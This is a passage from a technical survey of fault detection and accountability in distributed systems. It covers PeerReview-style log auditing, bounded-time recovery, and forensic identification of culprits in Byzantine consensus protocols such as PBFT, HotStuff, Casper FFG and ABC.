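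The auditor doesn't need to trust the audited machine, or even the logging software, because authenticators and replay reveal tampering, as they do in PeerReview.

The researchers tested this on Counterstrike, an online shooting game in which cheating is common. They downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and concluded, mainly by examining how the cheats worked, that an audit would detect every one because all of them had to be installed inside the virtual machine. To check this, they ran four of the cheats in real games, and each time the audits caught the cheater and cleared the honest players.

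Only about four of the 26 cheats would be detectable however a cheater implemented them. One of these, unlimited ammunition, is always detectable because no correct run of the game lets a player fire more shots than they have. But a program that aims the player's weapon could run outside the virtual machine and send it false mouse movements, which the replay would accept as ordinary input.

Playing the game this way was practical. The average frame rate fell 13%, from 158 to 137 frames per second, mostly because of the recording needed for replay rather than the tamper-evident log. Network delay rose to about 5 milliseconds, and the compressed log grew by 148 MB an hour. Auditing takes more computation because the auditor has to run everything again. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues needed 2,031 seconds to audit a 2,216-second recording. Players can audit one another during the game if their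 machines have spare processor cores, but the frame rate dropped to 104 when each player audited two others.

For programs that run for months, an auditor can check selected parts of the log, starting each time from a saved snapshot of the machine. The work is roughly proportional to the length of the part, plus a fixed amount for transferring the snapshot. But a fault in an unchecked part may permanently alter the machine's state, and later parts will then replay correctly from the altered state. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues therefore suggest also checking the parts in which a fault could have lasting effects, such as those recorded when the machine starts up or generates its keys. Spot checks work best when faults tend to recur and a single one does little harm.

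### Witnesses who skip their work

Auditing uses a witness's processor and network connection mainly for the benefit of others. If the witnesses belong to different people, each owner has a reason to leave the work to someone else. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) objects that PeerReview does not cope with such selfish nodes. (Its protocol is unrelated to the hypothetical FullReview in the PeerReview paper.) The objection is serious because selfishness can affect every witness at once. A calculation that assumes 10% of nodes are faulty is no help if most of the other 90% don't audit.

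FullReview adds incentives to the protocol so that nodes do better by following it. Diarra and colleagues prove that following it is a Nash equilibrium, so no node can gain by deviating if all the others comply. They tested it on video streaming and on onion routing, which hides who is communicating with whom by passing messages through several relays. FullReview detected faults despite selfish nodes and scaled as well as PeerReview, with only slightly more overhead. But a group of nodes might still gain by deviating together, and attackers might deviate even at a loss to themselves. To deal with these cases, the system still needs at least one correct witness for each faulty node.

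A company that runs all its own witnesses doesn't have this problem, since it can simply make them do the audits.

### Can the harm be undone, and how long can it last?

Detection comes after the fault, even when its overhead is low. Whether it is enough therefore depends on whether the harm can be undone and how long the harm can continue before it becomes permanent or intolerable.

Haeberlen and colleagues give the deletion of every copy of a file and a fault that makes a cash machine dispense money as two examples in which accountability alone is not enough. An audit a few seconds later can identify the faulty machine, but by then the cash is gone. The censored email object, by contrast, was recoverable because an archive still held its contents.

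Detection is enough for more faults when a system keeps backups. A file system that takes regular snapshots can return to an earlier one after a fault, as long as someone discovers the fault before corrupt data replaces the good snapshots. If the system keeps snapshots for a month, a nightly audit is frequent enough. Deferring audits to quiet hours, which saved so much capacity in the file-server test, is safe only if the audits still finish while a good snapshot remains.

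Sometimes a fault must be detected and corrected within seconds. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) compares this to a shop clerk who gives a customer too little change. The customer loses nothing if the clerk corrects the mistake immediately, but the money is hard to get back once the customer has left the shop. A second clerk could count all the change, but that would cost more than correcting the occasional error.

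They apply this idea to computers that control physical equipment, where faults can cause irreversible harm. Detection can still prevent that harm if the system recovers before it happens. An aircraft, for example, has inertia, and its control system already copes with disturbances such as turbulence, so a brief run of wrong commands will not push it outside its safe range if correct commands resume soon enough.

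Chen and colleagues say that a system has bounded-time recovery, with time limit R, if its outputs are correct whenever no new node has become faulty in the previous R seconds. The system must mask every fault if R is 0, and only has to recover eventually if R has no limit.

R, the time allowed for recovering from a fault, has to be shorter than the time the equipment can survive without correct outputs, because an attacker who controls several nodes can make them misbehave one after another. If damage begins after D seconds and up to f nodes can be faulty, Chen and colleagues recommend setting R to D/f. For example, if a chemical plant can tolerate six seconds of wrong commands and three of its controllers might be compromised, the system should recover from each fault within two seconds.

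PeerReview alone cannot meet such a limit because it guarantees only eventual detection. Chen and colleagues sketch a design that assumes a synchronous network with capacity reserved for evidence. Before the system starts, a planner assigns tasks to nodes for each combination of faulty nodes. When a node receives valid evidence against another, it switches to the plan for that case, which may drop less important tasks. For instance, an aircraft could shut down its in-flight entertainment to free computers for flight control. The nodes don't need to vote on when to switch because they all choose the same plan once they have the same evidence.

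The time limit also gives attackers new ways to interfere. They can flood the network with bogus evidence to delay the real evidence, so nodes must be able to reject bogus evidence quickly. A faulty node can also withhold a message and blame the recipient, and no signed message shows which of them is lying. Chen and colleagues suggest letting either node report a problem with the path between them, so that the system can route around it. A node that appears on many problematic paths is probably faulty.

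Several of the same researchers later built a system along these lines and presented it in *REBOUND* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2021). In a simulation based on the network of a Volvo XC90, an attacker interfered with cruise control while the car was supposed to hold 65 miles per hour. The system misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds before it recovered.

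## How can a consensus protocol name the culprits after it has failed?

PeerReview adds fault detection to a system from outside by having witnesses replay each node's log. A consensus protocol can also produce proof of misbehavior itself. It masks faults up to its bound, but if more nodes than that are faulty and correct nodes reach conflicting decisions, the signed votes behind those decisions identify many of the culprits. This guarantee, called accountable safety, also rules out any valid proof against a correct node.

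Much of the recent research comes from work on blockchains, which are ledgers that many nodes maintain together and extend one block of transactions at a time. If two correct nodes accept different blocks for the same position, someone may be able to spend the same money twice. The nodes often belong to strangers who could profit from this.

### The overlap that convicts

Let t be the number of faulty nodes a protocol is built to tolerate (f in earlier sections). In the simplest design, a node decides on a value once it has signed votes for that value from a quorum of n − t nodes.

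If one correct node decides 1 and another decides 0, their quorums share at least n − 2t nodes, and all of these nodes signed both values. A correct node votes only once, so the shared nodes are all faulty, and each one's pair of signatures proves it. The same overlap keeps a masking protocol safe within its bound.

With four nodes and t = 1, a decision takes three votes. If A decides 1 with votes from A, B and C, and D decides 0 with votes from B, C and D, then B and C are guilty.

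| Nodes (n) | Faults tolerated (t) | Votes per decision (n − t) | Provable culprits (n − 2t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 101 | 50 | 51 | 1 |

The third row shows that requiring more votes lets the protocol identify more culprits, but then 21 silent nodes can stop all progress.

No protocol for a network with unpredictable delays can promise to convict more than n − 2t nodes. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) prove in *As easy as ABC* that n − 2t faulty nodes can always make correct nodes disagree. When exactly that many are faulty, there are no other faulty nodes to convict.

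The last row is the case n = 2t + 1, which is possible only on a synchronous network. The overlap shrinks to a single node, and *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that no protocol can do better. For example, 101 nodes can be divided into a group P of 50 correct nodes, a group Q of 50 faulty nodes, and one faulty node R. Q sends nothing to P, so P and R have to decide without Q, and they choose 1. Meanwhile, Q and R simulate a separate run in which P is the silent group, and they choose 0.

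An investigator who collects every record can see that R took part in both runs. But the records also show that P and Q received no messages from each other, and they would look the same if P were the faulty group instead of Q. The investigator can therefore convict only R, although 51 nodes are faulty. Masking on a synchronous network needs fewer nodes, as the previous section explained, but leaves almost no evidence when it fails.

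### Conflicts across a change of leader

Culprits are harder to identify in real protocols because they can cause a conflict without voting twice in the same round. In most of these protocols, a leader proposes values and is replaced if progress stops. The period under one leader is called a view. A correct replica may have good reason to vote for different values in consecutive views, so two different votes do not always prove a fault.

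Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, handles this with locks. In a version that decides on a single value, each view has two rounds of voting. Once 2t + 1 replicas have voted for the leader's proposal, their votes form a prepare certificate. A replica that receives the certificate locks on the value and signs a second vote, the commit vote. A value with 2t + 1 commit votes is decided. A new leader collects signed lock reports from 2t + 1 replicas and must propose the value with the most recent lock, or any value if none of the replicas reports a lock. It sends the reports with its proposal, and replicas that see them may give up an older lock.

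Suppose that B and C are faulty in a group of four:

1. In view 1, A, B and C lock on the value 1 and sign commit votes for it. A decides 1. The network delays all messages to D, which has no lock.
2. In view 2, D is the leader and collects reports from B, C and itself. B and C falsely report that they have no lock.
3. D may now propose any value, and it proposes 0. B, C and D vote for it in both rounds, and D decides 0.

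D followed the protocol throughout. B and C broke it by signing commit votes in view 1, which a replica does only after locking, and then signing reports in view 2 that denied the lock. The investigator identifies B and C by comparing the signers of the commit votes (A, B and C) with the signers of the reports (B, C and D). Their votes for different values in different views don't prove fault, because a correct replica could also have voted that way after seeing three reports of no lock.

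The reports must come from the first view after the original decision in which replicas locked on a different value. After that view, correct replicas may have changed their locks too, so their reports would rightly omit the old lock.

### Small details that destroy the evidence

Sheng and colleagues use three numbers, (m, k, d), to measure how well a protocol supports this kind of investigation. If more than t but at most m replicas are faulty, and two correct replicas decide differently, the records of k correct replicas are enough to prove that at least d replicas are faulty. For protocols with n = 3t + 1, the best result in their main comparison is (2t, 1, t + 1). With 100 replicas, one correct replica's record is therefore enough to prove 34 replicas faulty, as long as no more than 66 are faulty.

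PBFT reaches this result if replicas sign every message. The faster version uses shared-key codes, which prove nothing to third parties, so no one can identify the culprits. Even with the records of all the correct replicas, an investigator can't tell which group of replicas invented the other's votes.

In HotStuff, a later protocol, a small change in design can lose the evidence. To save communication, a new HotStuff leader forwards only the most recent prepare certificate it knows of, instead of 2t + 1 lock reports. A locked replica may switch to a different value only if that certificate comes from a later view than its lock. A culprit is therefore a replica that signed a commit vote for one value and later voted for another, even though the leader's certificate was too old to justify the switch. To prove this, the investigator has to know which certificate the replica saw.

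Sheng and colleagues compare three variants that work equally well as consensus protocols. The variants differ only in what information about the leader's certificate a replica includes in its first-round vote.

| Variant | Detail that matters | Faulty replicas covered (m) | Records needed (k) | Provable culprits (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | signed votes and lock reports | 2t | 1 | t + 1 |
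| PBFT with shared-key codes | votes that receivers could forge | none | all are too few | 0 |
| HotStuff-view | vote includes the certificate's view number | 2t | 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff-hash | vote includes a hash of the certificate | 2t | t + 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff-null | vote includes neither | t + 1 | 2t | 1 |

In HotStuff-view, the investigator can tell from the votes alone that the certificate was too old. In HotStuff-hash, which matches the published protocol, the investigator also needs the leader's proposal to see what the hash refers to. Some correct replicas may hold only the votes and others only the proposal, so one replica's record may not be enough. In HotStuff-null, nothing connects a vote to a certificate. The culprits can claim that they had seen a newer certificate, and the investigator can't tell whether the votes come from the first view with a conflicting value. The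 investigator can then convict at most one replica, and none if t + 2 or more are faulty.

HotStuff normally uses threshold signatures, which combine a quorum's votes into one short signature that does not reveal who signed. Sheng and colleagues replace these with signatures that include a list of the signers, though this may require more communication.

In Algorand, a blockchain protocol for synchronous networks, replicas may change their value when they receive too few votes, so faulty replicas can cause a conflict just by withholding votes from some of the others. Nobody can prove afterwards whether a vote was withheld or the intended recipient is falsely denying that it arrived.

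The rules must also avoid blaming correct replicas. Sheng and colleagues found a case in which HotStuff-view, with the original voting rule, would identify a correct replica as faulty. Replica R signs a commit vote for 1 in view 5 and legitimately locks on 0 in view 6. In view 7 the leader proposes 0 again, but attaches an old certificate from view 4. The original rule lets R vote for the proposal because the value matches its lock. R's vote contains the view number 4, so together with R's commit vote from view 5, it looks like a violation. To prevent this, replicas must also check before voting that the certificate comes from the same view as their lock. HotStuff is safe and live without this check, so testing only for those properties would not reveal the need for it.

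### Protocols built to leave evidence

Casper FFG, which Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2017, makes each vote carry the necessary context. Its nodes, called validators, vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals in the chain. A vote is a signed link from an earlier checkpoint, the source, to a later one, the target. A checkpoint is justified if two-thirds of the validators have signed a link to it from another justified checkpoint, starting from the first block. It becomes final if two-thirds also sign a link from it to the checkpoint immediately after it. (Validators count in proportion to their deposits, which they can lose for breaking the rules.)

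Two acts are punishable:

1. signing two different votes whose targets have the same height, or position in the chain
2. signing a vote that spans another of one's own votes, with an earlier source and a later target

To see why these two rules are enough, suppose the checkpoint at height 5 is final because of a link from 5 to 6, and a later checkpoint on a conflicting branch also becomes final. If the conflicting branch has a justified checkpoint at height 5 or 6, at least a third of the validators voted for two targets at that height and broke the first rule. Otherwise the branch must have skipped both heights, for instance with a link from 4 to 7. Two-thirds of the validators signed that link and two-thirds signed the link from 5 to 6, so at least a third signed both and broke the second rule. The source in each vote serves the same purpose as the view number in HotStuff-view.

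*Polygraph*, by Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli (2019), was the first accountable Byzantine consensus algorithm for partially synchronous networks. If at least a third of the n nodes are malicious and correct nodes disagree, it eventually detects at least n/3 culprits. Civit and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee this within a fixed time. They also show that detecting equivocation is not enough, and that nodes need extra logs covering a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to n. For decisions between two values, Polygraph's worst-case communication is on the order of n⁴, compared with n³ for the underlying protocol.

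Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli also argued that PBFT could not be made accountable without significant changes or overhead. Sheng and colleagues replied that this depends on a narrow definition of accountability, under which the two nodes that disagree must identify the culprits alone. If an investigator may also collect evidence from other replicas, PBFT with signatures qualifies as accountable. In practice, someone then has to notice the conflict and collect that evidence.

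The ABC transformation in *As easy as ABC* avoids most of this difficulty by leaving the original protocol alone. It adds a signed confirmation at the end:

1. The nodes run any consensus protocol that tolerates t faults without relying on synchrony. Each node obtains a value but does not decide yet.
2. Each node signs a confirmation of its value and sends it to everyone.
3. A node decides once it has matching confirmations from n − t nodes.

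If at most t nodes are faulty, the correct nodes all obtain the same value from the first step, and since there are at least n − t of them, everyone receives enough confirmations. If two correct nodes decide differently, they hold two sets of n − t confirmations, and the simple overlap argument applies again. How the conflict arose and how many times the leader changed no longer matter, because a correct node never signs two confirmations.

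Faulty nodes can still refuse to confirm, but that can only prevent a decision. To cause a disagreement, they have to sign the evidence against themselves. Civit and colleagues contrast this with PeerReview, in which a faulty node can stay silent and remain suspected forever without being proven faulty. ABC gives no proof when the protocol stalls, though, and accountability for stalls requires stronger assumptions about the network.

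In normal operation, ABC adds two rounds in which every node sends a message to every other, and the extra bits sent grow with n². After a disagreement, the nodes exchange on the order of n³ messages to distribute the proofs. Civit and colleagues show that this is the lowest possible order of growth.

The condition that the original protocol must not rely on synchrony is important. *Accountable Safety Implies Finality* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2023) applies a similar add-on to a protocol for synchronous networks. Each replica signs at most one block per height, and a block needs signatures from 2t + 1 of the 3t + 1 replicas. Conflicting blocks still expose t + 1 culprits. But if messages are temporarily delayed, one faulty replica can cause correct replicas to sign different blocks. Correct replicas never change their signatures, so the system may remain stuck even after the network recovers.

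### How many faulty nodes can the evidence survive?

Sheng and colleagues report a limit of 2t faulty replicas for PBFT and for the two HotStuff variants that produce useful evidence. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, state that accountable safety is possible even if all but two nodes are faulty. Both are right, because the lower limit applies to particular protocols and depends on whether the decisive document ever reaches a correct replica.

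With 100 replicas and t = 33, 67 faulty replicas form a quorum on their own. They can run the intermediate view, in which the locks change, among themselves. Correct replicas then receive only two sets of commit votes from different views. Those votes alone don't prove that anyone is faulty, since a correct replica could have signed both if its lock had properly changed in between. The culprits hold the evidence that it had not, and they can withhold it.

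A protocol can close this gap by requiring a node to hold the evidence before it decides. LibraBFT, a variant of HotStuff built for Facebook's since-abandoned Diem cryptocurrency, does this as a side effect of its data format. A replica can't accept a block until it has the block's full contents, which include the certificate that the block builds on. Any replica that decides therefore holds the whole chain of certificates, and Sheng and colleagues calculate that the evidence remains available with up to n − 2 faulty replicas. In ABC, likewise, a node can't decide without n − t signed confirmations.

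At least two nodes must be correct in either case, because the failure is a disagreement between correct nodes. The number of guaranteed convictions does not rise with the number of culprits. In the example with 100 nodes, it stays at 34 even if 98 are faulty.

### Blame when every replica misbehaves

If all the replicas are faulty, they can agree to rewrite the ledger, and no correct replica holds a conflicting copy. *IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) solves this by giving evidence to the clients. The system is for ledgers run by a consortium of organisations that do not trust one another. A consortium can't easily make a mass failure less likely by adding replicas, because replicas run by the same member may fail together. The Diem consortium, for instance, had 26 members and so could have at most 26 independent replicas.

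When a client's transaction goes through, the client gets a receipt with signed messages from N − f of the N replicas, where f is the number of faults tolerated. The receipt commits the signers to the transaction, its position in the ledger and its result. It also commits them to everything before it in the ledger, because each signed message contains the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which changing any ledger entry changes the root. A short list of hashes is enough to show that a given entry belongs to the tree.

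In Shamis and colleagues' example, Alice has a receipt for a deposit of $1 million into Bob's account, and Bob has a receipt for a later balance query that does not show the money. Neither receipt looks wrong alone, and a withdrawal in between may explain the difference. Bob therefore asks an enforcer, such as a court, to obtain the ledger entries between the two transactions, and he replays them. If no correct execution fits both receipts, the audit yields proof against at least a third of the replicas and the members that run them.

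Receipts make replicas accountable even when they all agree. If every replica agreed on the same false balance, the replay can still be used to prove that the signers were at fault, because the clients hold evidence that the replicas can neither alter nor delete.

The enforcer is needed because the members might all refuse to hand over the ledger. It sets a deadline and penalises members that miss it. This reintroduces a timing assumption, although a court can choose a deadline generous enough that a correct member is unlikely to miss it. Missing the deadline also doesn't prove that a member was faulty. A client that never received a receipt has no evidence to present, and the implementation does not blame replicas for withholding receipts.

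IA-CCF has low overhead for such a strong guarantee. It processes over 47,000 transactions per second and delivers receipts after two network round trips. Each replica signs only once per batch of transactions. In its first vote, a replica signs the hash of a secret random number, and it later reveals the number instead of signing a second vote. Only that replica knew the number, so revealing it serves as a signature.

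### Accountability for protocols that expect only crashes

Many companies use consensus protocols, such as Raft and Paxos, that tolerate crashes but no Byzantine faults. These protocols need only 2f + 1 nodes to tolerate f crashes and decide by simple majority, so a single malicious node can cause a disagreement. *CFT-Forensics*, by Tang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), adds evidence of misbehavior to these protocols without replacing them.

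The attacks resemble those on PBFT. A malicious leader can give different followers different entries for the same position. A malicious voter can cause a conflict during an election. Suppose Mallory and Erin, two of three nodes, have committed an entry that Carol never received. Carol then stands for leader, and Mallory votes for her, although the rules forbid a node from voting for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. Carol wins by two votes to one and, with Mallory's help, commits a different entry at the same position.

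Tang and colleagues require leaders to sign the entries they propose and nodes to sign their votes. Each node keeps a certificate showing which majority stored the latest committed entry, and one for each leader showing which majority elected it. Mallory's signature appears in both the certificate for the first entry and the one for Carol's election, and the two are incompatible. The method guarantees at least one culprit after any disagreement, but it can't guarantee more because two majorities may have only one node in common.

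CFT-Forensics has less overhead than PeerReview, which records every message, because it exploits the structure of these protocols. Tang and colleagues calculate that it adds 58% less communication than PeerReview when copying log entries, even with PeerReview's witnesses switched off. When they built it into Raft, peak throughput was 87.8% of ordinary Raft's, and the delay was 44 milliseconds longer. In a test with a prototype central bank currency on a wide-area network, throughput fell by about 2% and the delay grew by 326 milliseconds. An auditor still has to collect and compare the nodes' records.

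### When participants come and go

All these methods count votes against a fixed number of participants. Bitcoin and similar blockchains let participants join and leave at any time, and continue even if most of them go offline. Their nodes usually accept the longest chain of blocks they have seen. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021) proves that no protocol can both keep making progress under such changing participation, with any positive share of faulty nodes, and guarantee to identify culprits after a disagreement.

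Suppose that half the nodes are faulty and build their own chain without communicating with the correct half, then publish it later. Each chain looks exactly as it would if the other half had been offline. A protocol that works with any number of participants must accept either chain alone, so it requires no quorum, and the two groups of participants do not overlap. A judge can see that the chains conflict but cannot tell which half is faulty.

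In *Accountable Safety Implies Finality*, Neu and colleagues later traced this to a more general result. If a protocol can convict t + 1 nodes after any disagreement, then t faulty nodes can't make it disagree, however slow the network is. For example, suppose a protocol has four nodes, and one faulty node can cause a disagreement when messages are delayed. Three faulty nodes on a fast network could produce the same records if two of them pretended that messages arrived late. A judge who convicted two nodes from these records would convict at least one correct node in the first case, where only one node is faulty. The protocol therefore can't guarantee two convictions. A protocol that stays live under changing participation can't rule out disagreement under arbitrary delays, so it can't be accountable.

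The protocol in the 2021 paper avoids this problem by keeping two ledgers. The full ledger follows the longest chain and keeps growing as long as fewer than half of the online nodes are faulty. From time to time, the nodes use an accountable consensus protocol to agree on a checkpoint, and everything up to the latest checkpoint forms the accountable ledger. If too many nodes are offline, checkpoints stop until they return. Each user chooses which ledger to rely on. Neu and colleagues suggest that a coffee shop might accept a small risk that a payment is reversed, while a car dealer might prefer to wait for the checkpoint. In their tests with 4,100 nodes around the world, the accountable ledger regularly caught up with the full one, even when a quarter of the nodes were attacking.

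### Designs from 2025 and 2026

*Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) presents ABC++, a successor to ABC in which a randomly chosen committee signs the confirmations instead of all the nodes. This makes total communication grow more slowly than n². The nodes need one extra round to decide and two more to detect a disagreement, or a number that grows with the logarithm of n if they reduce messages further. But a disagreement exposes only about a third of a committee rather than a third of all nodes. ABC++ also assumes that an attacker can't take over a node while a message to it is in transit.

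*BlueBottle*, by Vander Vos, Sonnino and colleagues (2025), uses accountability to justify a lower masking bound. A core group of perhaps 100 validators runs a fast protocol that tolerates faults in fewer than a fifth of them, instead of fewer than a third. This cuts the time to a decision from three message delays to two, and in tests it reduced latency by 20–25% compared with Mysticeti, the protocol it builds on. The core may fail more easily, but a larger group of guards watches for conflicting signatures. If they find any, the guards agree on the culprits, exclude them and restart the core. The guards need a synchronous network and an honest majority.

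BlueBottle clients who want more safety can wait two more message delays for a checkpoint. With n = 5f + 1 core validators, the overlap n − 2f is 3f + 1, so two conflicting checkpoints are possible only if more than 60% of the core signs both. The trade-off, as in the third row of the first table, is that it takes fewer silent nodes to halt the core.

In *Prefix Consensus For Censorship Resistant BFT*, Xiang, Tonkikh and Spiegelman (2026) use evidence of faults to limit censorship. In their protocol, every node proposes transactions in each round, and the nodes order the proposals by a shared ranking. A faulty node that sends its proposal to only some of the others can cause the proposals ranked below it to drop out of that round. The protocol then produces evidence of which node was responsible, and all correct nodes move it down the ranking. Once the network is stable, each faulty node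 can censor at most one round. The protocol demotes nodes rather than banning them because a slow network can make a correct node look responsible, and a demoted node can still take part.

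## Which faults can be proved, which only suspected, and which not seen at all?

PeerReview can only suspect a node that stays silent, and most of the consensus protocols in the previous section give no proof when nodes refuse to vote. Gaps like these are unavoidable for detectors that rely on messages alone. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov proved in 2009 that no such detector can catch certain faults, and they calculated how many extra messages it takes to detect the rest.

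### Facts and evidence

The model describes what happens in a system as an execution, a list of every event on every node, with its inputs and outputs. Each node sees only its own inputs and outputs, but it can use these to rule out some executions. If a node receives a message, for instance, it can rule out every execution in which nobody sent that message.

A fact is a set of executions, and a node knows the fact if the set contains every execution that fits what the node has seen. A node that knows two facts can combine them by keeping only the executions in both sets. If no remaining execution has every node in a given group behaving correctly, at least one node in that group must be faulty.

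A single node may not have observed enough to reach such a conclusion, so nodes have to share information. But faulty nodes can send false information, so a correct node accepts a fact from another node only if it comes with evidence, meaning a message that could not exist unless the fact were true. In this model, evidence consists of signed messages and can prove only that a node sent or received a particular message.

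Haeberlen and Kuznetsov illustrate this with nodes F, H, D and K. F and H should each send D a number from 1 to 10, and D should add the two numbers and send the total to K. K receives 23. The total can't exceed 20 if everyone follows the rules, so K knows that at least one of the other three is faulty. But it can't tell which, because there is a possible explanation for every combination of culprits:

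| F sends | H sends | D reports | Faulty nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 23 | D |
| 18 | 5 | 23 | F |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | H |
| 12 | 5 | 23 | D and F |
| 7 | 38 | 23 | D and H |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | F and H |
| 81 | 19 | 23 | D, F and H |

A log narrows down the possibilities. If D has to attach the signed numbers it received, K can check D's arithmetic and whether either number is out of range. D can't then blame F or H without a signature from one of them. The detector Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct for their proofs works this way, with each node attaching a full record of its steps to the messages it forwards.

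### Four classes of fault

Suppose that a group of correct nodes pool everything they know, including which messages they did not receive, and want to know whether a given set of suspects contains a faulty node. Three questions, asked in order, determine the class of the fault:

1. Could every node in the system be correct? If so, the fault is non-observable.
2. If not, could all the suspects still be correct? If so, the fault is ambiguous.
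3. If not, could all the suspects be correct if the group ignored missing messages and considered only those that nodes sent or received? If so, it is an omission fault. Otherwise it is a commission fault.

In simpler terms, a commission fault means sending what a correct node would not send, and an omission fault means failing to send what a correct node would send. Every fault belongs to exactly one class for a given group and set of suspects. The addition example can produce all four:

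| Class | What happens | Suspects | Can a detector always catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | F sends 12, H sends 5, and D covers for F by reporting 15 | D and F | no |
| Ambiguous | K receives 23 | D only | no |
| Omission | K never receives a total | D, F and H | yes |
| Commission | K receives 23 | D, F and H | yes |

In the non-observable case, K and H see nothing unusual, because F could have sent 10.

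The total of 23 appears twice because a fault's class depends on which nodes are suspects. A detector can guarantee to find a culprit if the suspects are D, F and H, but not if D is the only suspect. An ambiguous fault always becomes detectable if the set of suspects is expanded to include every node outside the group of correct ones, but the result is less precise.

### Two executions that look the same

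As in PeerReview, a detector has to be complete and accurate. Completeness here means that after a fault, some correct node eventually blames at least one suspect permanently. Accuracy means that no correct node permanently blames another correct node. The detector doesn't have to catch nodes that break only the detector's own rules, because that would take a second detector to check the first, and so on.

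No detector can meet both requirements for non-observable faults. To see why, compare two executions:

- In the good execution, every node is correct. F sends 10, H sends 5 and D reports 15.
- In the bad execution, F sends 12 and D still reports 15. D and F collude, and they send H and K exactly the messages they would have sent in the good execution, including any log entries the detector asks for.

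D and F can keep up this pretence because F can sign either a 10 or a 12. They can't forge signatures from H or K, but they don't need to, because H and K behave the same way in both executions and so supply the same signed messages. D and F can pass these messages on to each other. This may take extra time, but the network has no limit on delays, so a late message isn't proof of a fault.

H and K therefore receive the same messages in both executions. Their programs are deterministic, so they also reach the same verdict. If they blame D or F, they accuse a correct node in the good execution. If they blame nobody, they miss the fault in the bad one.

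The argument for ambiguous faults uses a different pair of executions. In the first, F sends 7, H sends 5 and D falsely reports 23. F then helps D by signing an 18 for D's log. In the second, F actually sends 18, and D correctly reports 23. K sees the same evidence both times, so a detector that blames D in the first execution also blames D in the second, where D is correct. The detector can safely blame F, who signed an illegal number in both, but that doesn't help if D is the only suspect.

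These results hold for every algorithm, but Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that the results may not apply if nodes can obtain other kinds of evidence, for example by knowing the maximum time a message can take.

### What detection costs in messages

For omission and commission faults, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov calculate how many messages the correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message in the original system. There are n nodes, of which at most f may be faulty. Agreement means all correct nodes end up blaming the same nodes.

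| Faults to detect | Messages per original message | Condition | With n = 10 and f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, with or without agreement | f + 2 | f + 2 < n | 7 |
| Omission, without agreement | 3f + 4 | f + 2 < n | 19 |
| Omission, with agreement | (n − 1)² | (n − 1)/2 < f < n − 2 | 81 |

Ten nodes with up to five faults satisfy all the conditions, because 7 is less than 10, and 5 lies between 4.5 and 8. Some detector achieves each figure, and no detector can do better in the worst case.

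The figure for commission faults covers the original message and f + 1 copies. A node that sends two conflicting messages can be caught only if at least one correct node sees both. Sending a copy of every message to the same f + 1 nodes ensures this, because at least one of them is correct. Agreement doesn't raise the figure, because a proof contains at most two messages and the nodes have to broadcast only one proof per culprit, however long the system runs.

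Detecting omission faults also takes f + 1 checkers, but each checker adds three messages for every original one. The sender gives the checker a copy. The checker can't be sure that the sender also sent the message to its destination, so it forwards the copy. The destination then confirms that it has the message. Without the forwarding, a faulty sender could show a message to the checker but not to the destination, and the destination would seem to be ignoring it. With the original message, the total is 1 + 3(f + 1), or 3f + 4.

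Agreement on omission faults takes many more messages because a missing message can arrive at any time and show that a suspicion was groundless. All the correct nodes then have to withdraw the suspicion, and in the worst case this happens after every message. If half the nodes or more may be faulty, a correct node can't rely on a majority opinion, so every node has to relay the evidence to all the others. If most nodes are sure to be correct, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov expect that 2f + 1 nodes could do the checking while the rest follow the majority of those nodes. This would take about n(2f + 1) messages. With 100 nodes and five faults, that is 1,100 instead of 9,801.

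Real systems can often do better than these worst cases. In the model, a node acts only when it receives something, so a node that held back copies to send together might never get another chance to send them. Real nodes have clocks, so PeerReview can send its authenticators in batches.

### Why silence is the hard case

PeerReview exposes a node for a commission fault because the fault leaves signed proof. An omission fault leaves none, so PeerReview only marks the node as suspected.

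*Multimmit* (2026), which presents a protocol for ordering transactions, makes a similar distinction. Some misbehaviour can be proved from a pair of signed objects, such as two votes by one node in the same view. Other misbehaviour is only "attributable". For example, if a leader includes a junk entry in its proposal, other nodes can challenge it to produce the signed header behind the entry. A correct leader can always produce this header and one that made up the entry cannot, but a missing answer is not proof, because a correct leader's answer may be late. Omission is "not even attributable", since it looks the same as slowness, and the protocol limits the damage instead of trying to identify the faulty node.

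Deadlines make omission easier to establish. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out that if the limits on communication and processing times are known, nodes can detect an omission within a finite time and then suspect the culprit forever. *GeoShield* (2025) applies this rule to real-time control systems spread over several regions. A message that misses its deadline counts as an omission fault, and the recipient discards it without checking its contents.

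But a deadline gives other nodes no evidence, because they can't tell a withheld message from a false complaint. The next two methods try to solve this by collecting reports from many nodes.

### Assigning blame for stalled progress

Accountable liveness guarantees that if a system stops making timely progress, culprits can be proved guilty. Ordinary liveness only requires each transaction to go through eventually, so no finite delay violates it, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore set a deadline.

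They also define a network that is unreliable for at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long stretch of time. The network is synchronous if x is 0 and only partially synchronous if x is 1. They prove that accountable liveness is possible only if x is below one half and fewer than half the nodes are faulty, at least for protocols that offer the usual guarantees under partial synchrony. Accountable safety does not require either condition.

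Both limits arise because when a node is silent, the only evidence against it is other nodes' reports. If most nodes are faulty, they won't report each other, so the correct minority's reports must be enough to convict them. But then a faulty minority could also convict correct nodes. Similarly, if the network is unreliable at least half the time, correct nodes can look faulty as often as faulty ones do.

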